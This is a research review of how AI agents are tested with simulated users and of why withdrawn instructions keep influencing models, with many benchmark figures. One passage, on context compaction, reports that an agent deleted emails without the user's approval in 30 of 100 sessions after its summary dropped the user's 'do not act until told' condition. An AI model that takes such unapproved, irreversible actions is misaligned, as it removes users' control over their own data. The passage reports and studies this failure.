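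Chen and colleagues compared their reactive simulator, BRIDGE, with three simpler methods on 200 pairs of scenario and model. The models passed 36.5% of cases with BRIDGE and 35.0% when the software replayed a recorded user. They passed 32.5% when given a ready-made conversation and asked to write only the last reply, and 43.5% when fixed templates stated each fact in turn. The templates probably made the task easier, because they never leave out a fact or phrase it loosely.

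The average for replayed messages is close to BRIDGE's, but individual verdicts often changed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues picked scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the second model the user messages from the first model's conversation. It passed in 45.8% of cases. In the reverse direction, when a model that had passed received the user messages from another model's failed conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases. When a model received its own recorded user again, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. The user's messages evidently carry traces of the model they answered, so a recording helps or hurts the next model. The 3.6% may understate ordinary variation, because it doesn't measure how often a verdict changes when the same model has a new conversation.

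### From a prose brief to a rule-based controller

The loosest design gives the language model playing the user only a prose brief, as τ-bench does. To make a customer change their mind, the builder adds an instruction to the brief and relies on the model to follow it at the right time.

A declared list of facts and goals gives the builder more control, because software or a reviewer can check which items the simulated user has mentioned. AgentChangeBench uses a list of goals, and IntentFlux uses a queue of edits. TurnFlow stores the opening message, the facts the user can reveal, the hard requirements and an ordered series of aims, each naming the facts the user should reveal at that point. A list fixes the content and the order, but a language model that decides how to respond to each reply can still skip an item or repeat one that no longer fits.

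The strictest design that still lets the simulated user react to the agent has a rule-based controller choose the user's next action, and the language model only puts that action into words. BRIDGE and Drift-Bench++ both have such a controller. BRIDGE leads every conversation to the same final request, while Drift-Bench++ has no fixed ending and leaves the user's changes partly to chance.

### BRIDGE on one exchange

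BRIDGE produces each user message in three steps: perceive, decide and generate. Suppose it plays the hotel user, whose current aim is to drop the star rating (the exchange is invented, and TurnFlow itself uses no tools). The agent has just written, "I'll look for four-star hotels in the centre. Which night do you need?"

| Step | Carried out by | Result in this exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | a language model | The agent asks about the night, which it doesn't know yet. It has made no mistake, since four stars is still what the user asked for. |
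| Decide | fixed rules | Supply missing information: the night is Friday. Also reveal the fact due under the current aim: the rating no longer matters. |
| Generate | a language model | "Friday. And never mind the stars, actually." |

In the perceive step, the model fills in a structured record of the agent's actions and questions, the criteria the agent has met or missed, any information gaps or violations, and how tense the conversation has become. The decide step uses this record to choose a type of response, following a fixed order of priority. The options include correcting the agent, supplying information, exposing a contradiction, pressing a constraint harder and closing the topic. The generate step receives the chosen type of response, its content and a description of the user's personality. An aim can also prescribe the user's attitude, such as resisting a suggestion or holding back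 an important fact.

The rules use the record, not the agent's wording, so two agents whose replies have the same effect on the aim get the same kind of response. For example, "When are you arriving?" and "Which night do you need?" both lead to "Friday". This makes conversations with different agents comparable, but only to the extent that the perceive step records the replies correctly. If that step missed a question from the agent, the rules would produce the wrong response.

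To test BRIDGE, Chen and colleagues ran 40 scenarios with three simulated users, which all used the same language model and talked to the same tested model. The first user had only the full description. The second had instructions, fixed in advance, for what to reveal at each turn. The third was BRIDGE. A conversation passed a manual check only if the user reached the intended final request and revealed every critical fact without giving away the answer or contradicting itself.

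| Challenge | Full description only | Fixed instructions per turn | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful multi-constraint following | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Scope creep | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Constraint collision | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Preference override | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Goal shift | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 3 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The simulated user with fixed instructions still made mistakes, even though it knew what to say next. In one scenario, the tested model has to notice that a live call at 4:30 pm clashes with the user leaving the office at 4:15. The simulated user asked for the weekly schedule as planned but never mentioned leaving, so no model could have found the clash. In the camp scenario, the simulated user gave away the answer by announcing that Camp Gamma was the only option, then chose Camp Beta anyway.

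The check measures whether the simulated user reaches the planned ending, which BRIDGE is designed to ensure. A real parent might well stretch the budget, but the check would count that as an error. Three annotators also rated 40 BRIDGE conversations for realism, averaging 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.6 for coherence, and marked 5.8% of turns as template-like. The messages therefore sound plausible, but the ratings don't show how often real users would behave this way.

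### Five kinds of user in Drift-Bench++

Zhang and colleagues base the five user types in Drift-Bench++ on Scott and Bruce's General Decision-Making Style framework, which distinguishes rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous decision-making. Each type is a set of numbers that the software applies.

| | Rational | Dependent | Avoidant | Intuitive | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
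| Requirements revealed per answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of volunteering another | 10% | 35% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of declining to answer | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Units of patience at the start | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Chance of explaining a rejection | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Opportunities to change their mind | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of reconsidering after a relevant question | 20% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 60% |

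Suppose the agent asks the Avoidant hotel user, "Does it have to be four stars?" A language model matches the question to one of the user's requirements. It receives only neutral identifiers and general types, such as "rating", so it can't leak the requirements' values. The software then draws a random number to decide whether the user answers, which the Avoidant user does half the time. If they answer, the software passes the value to the language model, which puts it into a sentence. A separate check reads the message and credits the agent with the information only if the message contains it.

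Two rules prevent a reluctant user from making the task impossible. If the agent asks about the same requirement twice in a row, or four times in all, the user has to answer. If the software can't match three questions in a row to any requirement, the user must volunteer one. Persistence therefore works, but it uses up patience. An agent that needs two questions to get one answer from the Avoidant user has used 4 of the 8 units.

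The software also uses separate random-number sequences for general behaviour, the choice of a new intent, changes prompted by questions, and scheduled changes. With a single sequence, every additional question would use up a number and alter the user's later changes of mind. Two agents on the same task would then face different users merely because one had asked more questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the five user types come across in conversation, using two language models from different families as judges. In the first test, the judges read the first eight user messages of a conversation and matched them to one of five descriptions, presented in random order (guessing would be right 20% of the time). In the second, they read the first six user messages from each of two conversations on different tasks and decided whether the same type of user had written both (guessing would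 be right half the time). Zhang and colleagues report that the judges did substantially better than chance on both tests for every type.

This shows that the simulated users' messages reflect their settings, but not that real people who avoid decisions decline half of all questions. Zhang and colleagues chose that number, and they describe the settings as conditions for a stress test, not estimates of how common such users are. Some types are also easy to recognise by design, since a user who keeps declining to answer fits the Avoidant description in almost any wording.

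### Rebuilding real sessions

SWE-Together (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the user's wishes from real programming sessions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The software reconstructs a developer's session, and a simulated developer pursues the original aim while adapting its feedback to what the new agent has done. The evaluation also checks that the simulated developer's guidance stays within the scope of the original task.

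Zhou and colleagues rebuild sessions in a similar way. A language model reads the original conversation, the finished files and the uploaded material, and writes a profile of the user's goal, constraints, preferences, manner and stopping conditions. The new session opens with the user's real first message and files. A simulated user then follows the profile, inspects the agent's work and gives feedback for up to 30 turns.

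Real sessions contain real changes of mind, but people made those changes in response to the original agent. Someone who switched to the airport after seeing the prices of central hotels might have had no reason to switch if a different agent had found a cheap one. The builder then has to either repeat the change anyway or leave it out, and leaving it out removes what made the session useful for testing changes.

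Complaints cause a related problem. If the original agent made many mistakes, the user probably complained a lot, and the profile may describe complaining as part of the user's character. The simulated user then keeps criticising a new agent that does everything right. Zhou and colleagues call this a profile extraction artifact and deliberately introduced it in one experiment.

In one rebuilt session, a beginner wants to start a YouTube channel without appearing on camera. The real user picked alternate history as the topic, while the simulated user chose mysteries of the internet and went on to a matching name and logo. Two existing measures gave the simulated user a perfect score for keeping to the goal, but the one by Zhou and colleagues counted the change of topic as a major drift. That verdict is questionable because both users asked the agent for ideas and then chose one, so the difference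 may come from a different agent's suggestions. In another session, the real user repeatedly asked for a payment card in 8K resolution, and the simulated user accepted an ordinary high-definition image. This error is clearer because the requirement was in the profile. In a test of mid-task changes, it would amount to an unplanned retraction of that requirement.

### Error rates that cannot be compared

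Several groups have counted how often simulated users leave their script, and their results differ widely. The AURA review of τ-bench's airline tasks found the user off-script in 11 of 50 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests how agents deal with users while operating tools, found 4 wrong replies out of 312. TurnFlow's check found that 5 of 40 BRIDGE conversations failed. τ²-Bench separates critical errors from benign ones.

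The simulated users in AppWorld-UL and τ-bench could be equally reliable, even though their error rates are 1.3% and 22%, because the first figure is a percentage of replies and the second is a percentage of conversations. If 1.3% of replies were wrong, independently of one another, and a conversation had 20 user replies, about 23% of conversations would contain at least one wrong reply.

Definitions of an error also differ, and a lenient one can make a poor simulated user look good. Giving the wrong order number can ruin a run, while giving the right one in an odd tone is a benign error at most. TurnFlow counts omitting a critical fact or disclosing information too early as a failure, but not unnatural phrasing.

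The samples are also small. With 5 failures in 40 conversations, BRIDGE's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 26%. The harm from an error also depends on the agent, since one that confirms the request before booking may discover that the user has misspoken. To compare two simulated users fairly, reviewers would have to apply the same definition of failure to conversations on the same tasks with the same agent.

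Reviewing conversations by hand is slow, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could find the errors. They planted ten defects in rebuilt sessions, such as giving the user a different goal, removing constraints, moving all requirements to the first messages, making the user stop early, or having the user approve broken work. Two existing sets of measures, from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six defects, and a third, from VISTA, detected five. Their combined scores even favoured the users who approved broken work. The new set by Zhou and colleagues detected all ten.

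The same team chose the defects and built the measures, which probably helps their result. A set of measures also counts as detecting a defect if just one of them falls reliably across many sessions, which is much easier than identifying a single bad conversation. When Zhou and colleagues set their best measure for single sessions to let through only 5% of the defective ones, it kept just 10% of the sound ones, so filtering test runs this way would discard nearly all the good ones.

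Researchers can also test a simulated user without looking for its errors, by replacing its language model and seeing whether the agent's score changes. In *Lost in Simulation*, a GPT-4o agent worked through all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench with four different models as the customer. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In a similar experiment on 100 TurnFlow scenarios, Chen and colleagues replaced the model behind BRIDGE, and no tested model's pass rate changed by more than 4 points. This fits the idea that tighter rules leave less up to the simulator model, although the two tests also differ in many other ways.

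### Simulated customers beside people

Three studies from 2026 compare simulated users with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in τ-bench retail tasks. They were divided into nine groups by country, dialect and age, most with about 40 people. Each person attempted 4 of 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. To vary the difficulty, the researchers had first run every task five times with a simulated customer and chosen three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

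With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks, not far below the 50% average of the six difficulty levels, but the results differed more within each level. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. The gap between simulated and human results averaged 15.1 points, weighted by the number of attempts at each level. Part of this gap may be chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row would sometimes succeed on a sixth attempt, even with the same simulated customer.

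The gap also varied by dialect. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). The simulated customer was more polite than the participants and asked more questions. An agent that does well with it may therefore do worse with people who write differently, and a single average would not show the difference.

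*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers more tasks and many more simulators than the first study. The researchers recruited 451 adults to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, using three separate groups to show how much people differ from one another. They compared 31 language models with these participants on communication style, how the customer spreads information over the conversation, clarification, reactions to the agent's errors, task outcomes, and ratings of the agent afterwards. The User-Sim Index, from 0 to 100, is the average of the six scores.

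For each measured habit, the score compares the rate M in the simulator's messages with the rate H in people's messages:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of messages and a simulated customer did so in 5%, the score would be 100 × 10 / 25 = 40. Equal rates give a score of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information early, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people tended to push back. Four models trained to imitate people scored between 47 and 67, lower than most general models in the main comparison. Simulators also rated the agents too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

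Much of the difference between simulated users and people is in style. The best simulator in the main comparison scored 61 on communication, while people scored 87. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put agents in an "easy mode" that inflates their success rates, but some simulator models distort outcomes much less than style. GPT-4o's average error on task outcomes was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, while GPT-5.1's was 0.172.

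### Users with projects of their own

Participants in both τ-bench studies followed written instructions to act out someone else's goals. *On Evaluating User Simulators* uses 351 sessions in which 348 users, working in 23 languages, pursued their own goals with agents on web apps, games, designs and other projects. The researchers rebuilt the sessions with six simulators and scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on three levels. The first compares the resulting ranking of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The second compares patterns across all sessions, such as the mix of requests and complaints. The third checks whether each simulated user kept the original user's goal, constraints and manner.

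| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Patterns across sessions | Single sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The researchers built the profile-based simulators themselves. Their Sonnet 5 version has the highest overall score, but SimulatorArena's simulator ranks the agents more like real users do. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine agents, it put about 30 in the same order as real users did, and the Sonnet 5 version about 26, judging by the published rank correlations and assuming no ties. A simulated user can therefore stay close to the original person and still be unreliable for deciding which agent is better. The reference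 ranking also has a weakness, since the same language model classified the reactions of real and simulated users, and any bias it has may affect both.

Simulated users often gave the agent too much help. In one real session, a user complained that a screen overlay for a game wasn't updating. The simulated version of this user diagnosed a programming error and told the agent which functions to call. Terra's simulated users sent messages with code 3.46 times as often as real users did.

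None of the three studies tests how agents handle mid-task changes. The two τ-bench studies give every participant a fixed brief. The sessions in *On Evaluating User Simulators* probably contain many changes, since users refine their projects as they go, but the study doesn't single them out. If a simulated user changes its goal on its own, that counts as a defect of the simulator. The researchers give no weight to messages that extend or redirect the task when they calculate users' satisfaction with an agent. The studies therefore can't show whether simulated users announce changes the way people do, or at similar moments.

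Their results do suggest where simulated users and people might differ. A simulated user that tends to give all its information early may reveal a planned change before the agent has done any work that the change could affect. One that quietly adapts to the agent's mistakes may accept the Alder after asking for the airport. A person would be more likely to write "I said the airport", which would give the agent a second chance to notice its mistake.

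### Users who do not cooperate

Several projects try to correct simulated users' tendency to be too cooperative. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) also report this problem in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, and they generate more realistic user personas to test agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, τ-Trait varies the user's traits while keeping the goal the same, and CompanionBench models users who reveal personal matters in stages and sometimes withdraw. BRIDGE can make a user resist advice or withhold an important fact, but only where the scenario calls for it.

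In Drift-Bench++, Just Ask does badly in retail with the Avoidant user. Refusals are only one possible reason, because this user also has less patience than the Rational one and seldom explains a rejection. Changing one setting at a time would show which of these matters.

Errors in the simulator are harder to recognise when the simulated user is uncooperative. If the hotel user declines to say whether the stars still matter, an observer can't tell from the transcript whether the software selected the refusal or the language model omitted the fact. Drift-Bench++ makes this clear by recording each decision before the language model puts it into words. If the simulated user followed a prose brief instead, a reviewer could only compare the reply with the instructions and guess.

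### What tighter control costs

The tighter designs make it easier to compare agents. If every agent receives the same change under the same rules, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the agents. Researchers can also count the simulated user's errors, since they have a record of what the user should have done.

The rules also determine which kinds of change occur. When a scheduled change is due in Drift-Bench++, the software picks an addition with a probability of 25%, a retraction with 25%, a revision with 30% and a switch of goal with 20%. If the graph doesn't offer one of these, the software picks among the rest. The deployed sessions that Zhang and colleagues examined contained all four kinds, which supports including them, but the proportions are a design choice. An agent that handles revisions well but goal switches badly would get a different average score if the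 proportions changed. Reporting the score for each kind separately would avoid this problem.

The timing of the change is artificial as well. In Drift-Bench++, it depends on the simulated user's patience and the agent's questions, whereas a real person is more likely to change their mind because they have learned something, such as the price of the Alder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limits of TurnFlow, calling it a controlled stress test that doesn't estimate how often its situations arise in everyday conversations.

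Neither scripted nor unscripted simulated users change their instructions as real people do. Unscripted changes come from a model that tends to be polite, well informed and easily satisfied. The builder of a test can plan and inspect scripted changes, so they are usually the better option when each run must have a right answer, provided that people have checked that the changes are plausible.

One direct check would be to give people the same scripted changes and let them choose the wording and timing. τ-bench already supports this, since both studies replaced its simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the checker. Participants could receive a sealed second instruction, "you no longer care about the stars", to open once the agent has proposed a hotel. The results would show whether agents recover from a change as often when a person announces it as when a program does.

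## Why withdrawn instructions keep influencing the agent

When the hotel user says "never mind the stars", the star requirement no longer applies, but the original instruction stays in the conversation, along with the shortlist the model made to satisfy it. If the model then books the Alder instead of the Birch, there are at least four possible reasons.

| Explanation | What happens in the hotel search | What should help |
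|---|---|---|
| The conversation is longer | The model loses track of details, including some that never changed | Fewer turns |
| The old and new values both remain in the text | The model reads "at least four stars" and "never mind the stars" and follows the wrong one | Removing or marking the old message |
| Conclusions outlive the instruction | The model accepts the new message but picks from its old shortlist, which leaves out the Birch | Discarding the shortlist |
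| The model commits too early | The model settled on the Alder before the user had finished, and sticks to it | Waiting before answering |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and a failed run looks the same whichever is responsible. A test has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart.

### Requirements that arrive one by one

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a simpler case, in which the user reveals a task gradually and never takes anything back. They split 600 instructions into single pieces of information, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks were to write programs, database queries, calls to software functions, table captions and summaries, and to solve school maths problems.

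In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. If the user mentions the melting only after the model has answered "three hours" (60 divided by 20), the model has to abandon a figure that appears in its own earlier reply.

The 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When a single message listed all the pieces, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

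The transcripts fit early commitment. For programs and maths problems, the average score was 31 out of 100 when models gave their first complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Correct programs from split conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs written in one go, perhaps because the models patched their first attempts instead of starting over. But the models chose when to answer, so conversations with early answers may have differed in other ways from those with late answers.

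The experiment is less informative about the other explanations. A split conversation has more turns than a single message and also contains the model's own attempts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. One additional task, in which the user supplied a document for translation two sentences at a time, gives a hint about length. Neither of the two tested models lost quality, probably because each batch could be translated without revising the last. The experiment could not show what a withdrawn instruction does, because every requirement stayed in force to the end and the only obsolete material was the models' own guesses.

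Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the loss comes from the model misunderstanding what the user means, not from a lack of ability. They report a method that reduces the loss in several models. This explanation is plausible for a request that leaves things out. It fits "never mind the stars" less well, because there the user has said plainly what no longer counts.

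Newer models still show this loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on 627 such instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 usable model-task pairs, about a third, the result was clearly worse when the user revealed the task gradually.

### Replaced values and withdrawn conditions

IntentFlux (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) adds obsolete instructions to tasks of this kind. Like Li and colleagues' test, it has 627 source tasks, and the number in each of the six categories also matches, so the two tests apparently share their material.

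Each IntentFlux task starts from a final request with a known answer. The builders then place two kinds of obsolete instruction earlier in the conversation. A variant is a plausible alternative value that the user later replaces with the right one. A decoy is a plausible extra condition that the user later withdraws. The builders keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the checker's verdict.

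If the final request leads to the Alder, "near the airport" could serve as a variant for the location and a guest score of at least 8.5 as a decoy. A guest score of at least 7 would not work as a decoy because the Alder, with 7.9, meets it.

The simulated user has a queue of messages for each goal and a separate queue for decoys.

| Queue | First | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Location | near the airport | in the centre instead |
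| Stars | at least four | |
| Decoys | a guest score of at least 8.5 | the guest score doesn't matter |

At each turn, the simulator picks one queue and sends its next message. The user can mention the guest score before or after the airport, but can't withdraw a condition before stating it. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the request.

Zhang and colleagues set three levels of load, which allow up to one, three or five variants per goal and the same number of decoys. The actual averages were lower, at 2.24 variants and 2.50 decoys for the highest level. As the load rose, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score fell from 0.476 to 0.419, then 0.384. Its score on one set of programming tasks fell from 0.582 to 0.273, while its score on function calls rose slightly. The average conversation also grew from 13.2 to 37.1 turns, so this comparison can't separate the effect of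 obsolete instructions from the effect of length.

### The drift gap in eight models

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues count only tasks with full credit and calculate a drift gap:

drift gap = share solved when the final request comes in one message − share solved when it emerges from the changing conversation.

At the highest load, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74 of the 125 test tasks (0.592) when it received the instructions in one message and 23 (0.184) when they changed during the conversation, a gap of 0.408.

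| Model | One message | Low load | Medium load | High load | Gap at high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
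| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.360 |

The gaps are far too large to be chance, since the lowest bound of any model's 95% confidence interval is 0.264. A good score on single messages did not prevent a large gap. Qwen3.6 Plus had both the highest single-message score and the widest gap.

The scores look low partly because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions and summaries, which have graded scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash earned full credit on none of them, with or without instruction changes. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks without changes and 33 with them.

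The gap reflects every difference between a single message and a long conversation, including the simulated user's mistakes. In a sample of 100 of the simulated user's messages, 96 matched the edit they were meant to express. Most of the faults were redundant repetitions, which should do little harm. The gap also doesn't identify which failed answers would have satisfied an earlier version of the request, as staleness in Drift-Bench++ does.

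### The same number of turns without edits

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length with a second set of conversations that had the same number of turns and about as much user text. In these, the user states the final request in the first message and afterwards only confirms that nothing has changed. The table gives Qwen3.5-122B's average scores, this time with partial credit.

| Tasks | One message | Same turns, no edits | With edits |
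|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, LiveCodeBench (10) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Programs, HumanEval (10) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Maths (21) | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Database queries (21) | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Function calls (21) | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| Captions (24) | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Summaries (18) | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.188 |
| All (125) | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

Of the total loss of 0.309, only 0.044 appears when the conversation gets longer without edits. The other 0.265 appears when the request changes, so the number of turns is not the main cause, at least for this model.

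Even the small loss from extra turns comes only from maths, where the model solved six fewer problems in the longer conversations and edits made no further difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to premature commitment. It is unclear how that would arise here, because the model had the whole problem from the first message and so had no missing details to guess.

The control differs from the edited conversations in more than the edits, because it gives the whole request at the start instead of in pieces. The loss of 0.265 therefore mixes the effect of obsolete instructions with the effect of gradual disclosure, which Laban and colleagues had already measured. A third set of conversations that revealed the final request piece by piece, without variants or decoys, would have separated the two effects. The control also can't separate the effect of variants from that of decoys, or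 the effect of the edits' content from that of their wording and order.

### A few corrections and many

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* comes closer to that separation because it also tests each kind of change by itself, twice per conversation. GPT-5.5 had these success rates, in percent:

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
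| Two requirements revealed later | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two requirements revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |

Two revisions lowered GPT-5.5's score by two to four points in three of the areas. In coding it scored four points higher, a difference of two tasks out of 50. Late requirements lowered scores much more than revisions did in web search, and task switches lowered them more in maths and database queries. A strong recent model can evidently handle a few plain corrections. The large losses in IntentFlux probably require many obsolete items, or obsolete items combined with gradual disclosure.

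Tests of simple recall suggest why the number of updates matters. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates, like successive blood pressure readings in a patient's record, and asked for the latest value of each of 46 items. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same item. Accuracy also fell with more updates when the total length of the text stayed constant. Telling the model that the earlier values were out of date helped only a little.

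In Wang and Sun's test, larger models resisted the old values longer. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which compares 39 models, also found earlier values interfering with the latest one, but there a model's size did not predict how well it resisted. Neither test gives much evidence of how often old values interfere when a hotel user changes the location once, since a single key in Wang and Sun's test could have hundreds of old values.

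Some failures after an edit don't involve an old value. Zhang and colleagues found in IntentFlux transcripts that agents often correctly dropped goals that the user had deleted. In function calls, a common error after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong place. The hotel agent would make this error if it searched for a hotel named "Centre" rather than one in the centre.

### What the model wrote under the old instruction

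Deleting a user's old message, or marking it as withdrawn, leaves the model's replies to it in the conversation, where they can still influence the model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a real chat. A user asked for code to group data with UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model switched to t-SNE but kept the distance measure from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the conversation, the same model wrote correct code.

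Li and colleagues measured how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer in conversations where the user reveals a task gradually. In finished conversations, they replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, it rose by 0.069, and by 0.068 when the replacement text was as long as the original reply, so the gain came from removing what the model had written, not from shortening the conversation.

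Researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. Most replacements did not change the result, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved it. Some of these improvements may be luck, since there were about six attempts per conversation.

The model's own replies therefore do some harm, but removing all of them brings only a small average gain, presumably because some contain useful work. These conversations contain no withdrawn instructions, however, and replies written to follow an instruction that no longer applies may do more harm.

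### A weaker result for agents that act

The IntentFlux results so far come from tasks that end in an answer, such as a program or a number. Zhang and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 100 tasks from VitaBench, where an agent uses tools in simulated delivery, shop and travel services. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the user and scored how fully each result met a list of criteria.

| Condition | Average partial credit | Tasks fully solved |
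|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.697 | 19 of 100 |
| Changes, final request not repeated | 0.594 | 19 of 100 |
| Changes, user repeats the final request at the end | 0.720 | 19 of 100 |
| Changes, true final request supplied to the agent | 0.764 | 31 of 100 |

Changing instructions mid-task lowered partial credit by 0.103 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.180), but the agent fully solved 19 of 100 tasks with or without changes. The evidence that obsolete instructions make acting agents fail is therefore weaker than the evidence from final answers, since it rests on partial-credit scores from one judge for one tested model. The number of fully solved tasks is also a coarse measure here, because the agent solved so few even without changes.

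When the agent received the true final request, it did better than in runs where the instructions never changed. A tidy list apparently helps with these tasks even when nobody has changed their mind, so not all of the gain from supplying the list comes from correcting drift.

### Summaries keep the wrong things

Compaction, the step in which Claude Code and similar software summarize long conversations, might also remove obsolete instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing systems on the same medium-load conversations with Qwen3.5-122B. The model scored 0.367 without either system, 0.354 with Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with OpenHarness, which compacts in two phases. The 0.367 is lower than the 0.469 in the length experiment because it comes from a different set of runs. Neither system's score differs enough from 0.367 to mean much on 125 tasks.

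An accurate summary can still lead the agent to follow a withdrawn instruction. "The user wanted four stars, then said the stars don't matter" includes both the old requirement and its withdrawal. "Shortlist: Alder and Elm" is worse because it gives the result of the old requirement without mentioning the requirement, so a later reader has no reason to doubt the shortlist.

Summaries also lose instructions that still apply. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the user's condition. Repeating the condition in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Across their wider tests, the summaries kept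 only 17% of such conditions on average. A separate program that extracted the conditions and attached them to the summary kept over 90%.

Ordinary test scores can hide this loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction barely changed the task scores of two models with very long context windows, but on average about one of three user rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone far more often than requested features. A hotel agent might similarly remember to find a central hotel but forget that the user wanted to approve the booking.

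Updating notes is hard even for a strong model. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested recall of facts that had changed during a conversation, such as where someone lives. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions correctly with the full conversation and 77% when it relied on short notes that it rewrote after each session. Many of the errors were missing facts, not outdated ones. Patel works for the company Vrin and used only 78 questions, but the result fits the finding that a few updates cause little trouble when the model can still see them.

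When a user changes their requests, a summary therefore has to drop what they withdrew and keep everything else. The IntentFlux scores don't show which of these the two summarising systems failed to do.

### A running list of requirements

StateForge, which Zhang and colleagues built for this problem, keeps a list of the user's current requirements. After each user message, a language model acting as a tracker updates the list. It marks which entries the user stated and which were inferred from those, so that it can remove an inference when the user drops the requirement behind it. If the hotel user drops the star rating, the tracker should delete both "at least four stars" and "shortlist: Alder and Elm". StateForge then inserts the list between the earlier conversation and the latest message. A final check compares the answer with the required format and can make the model try again.

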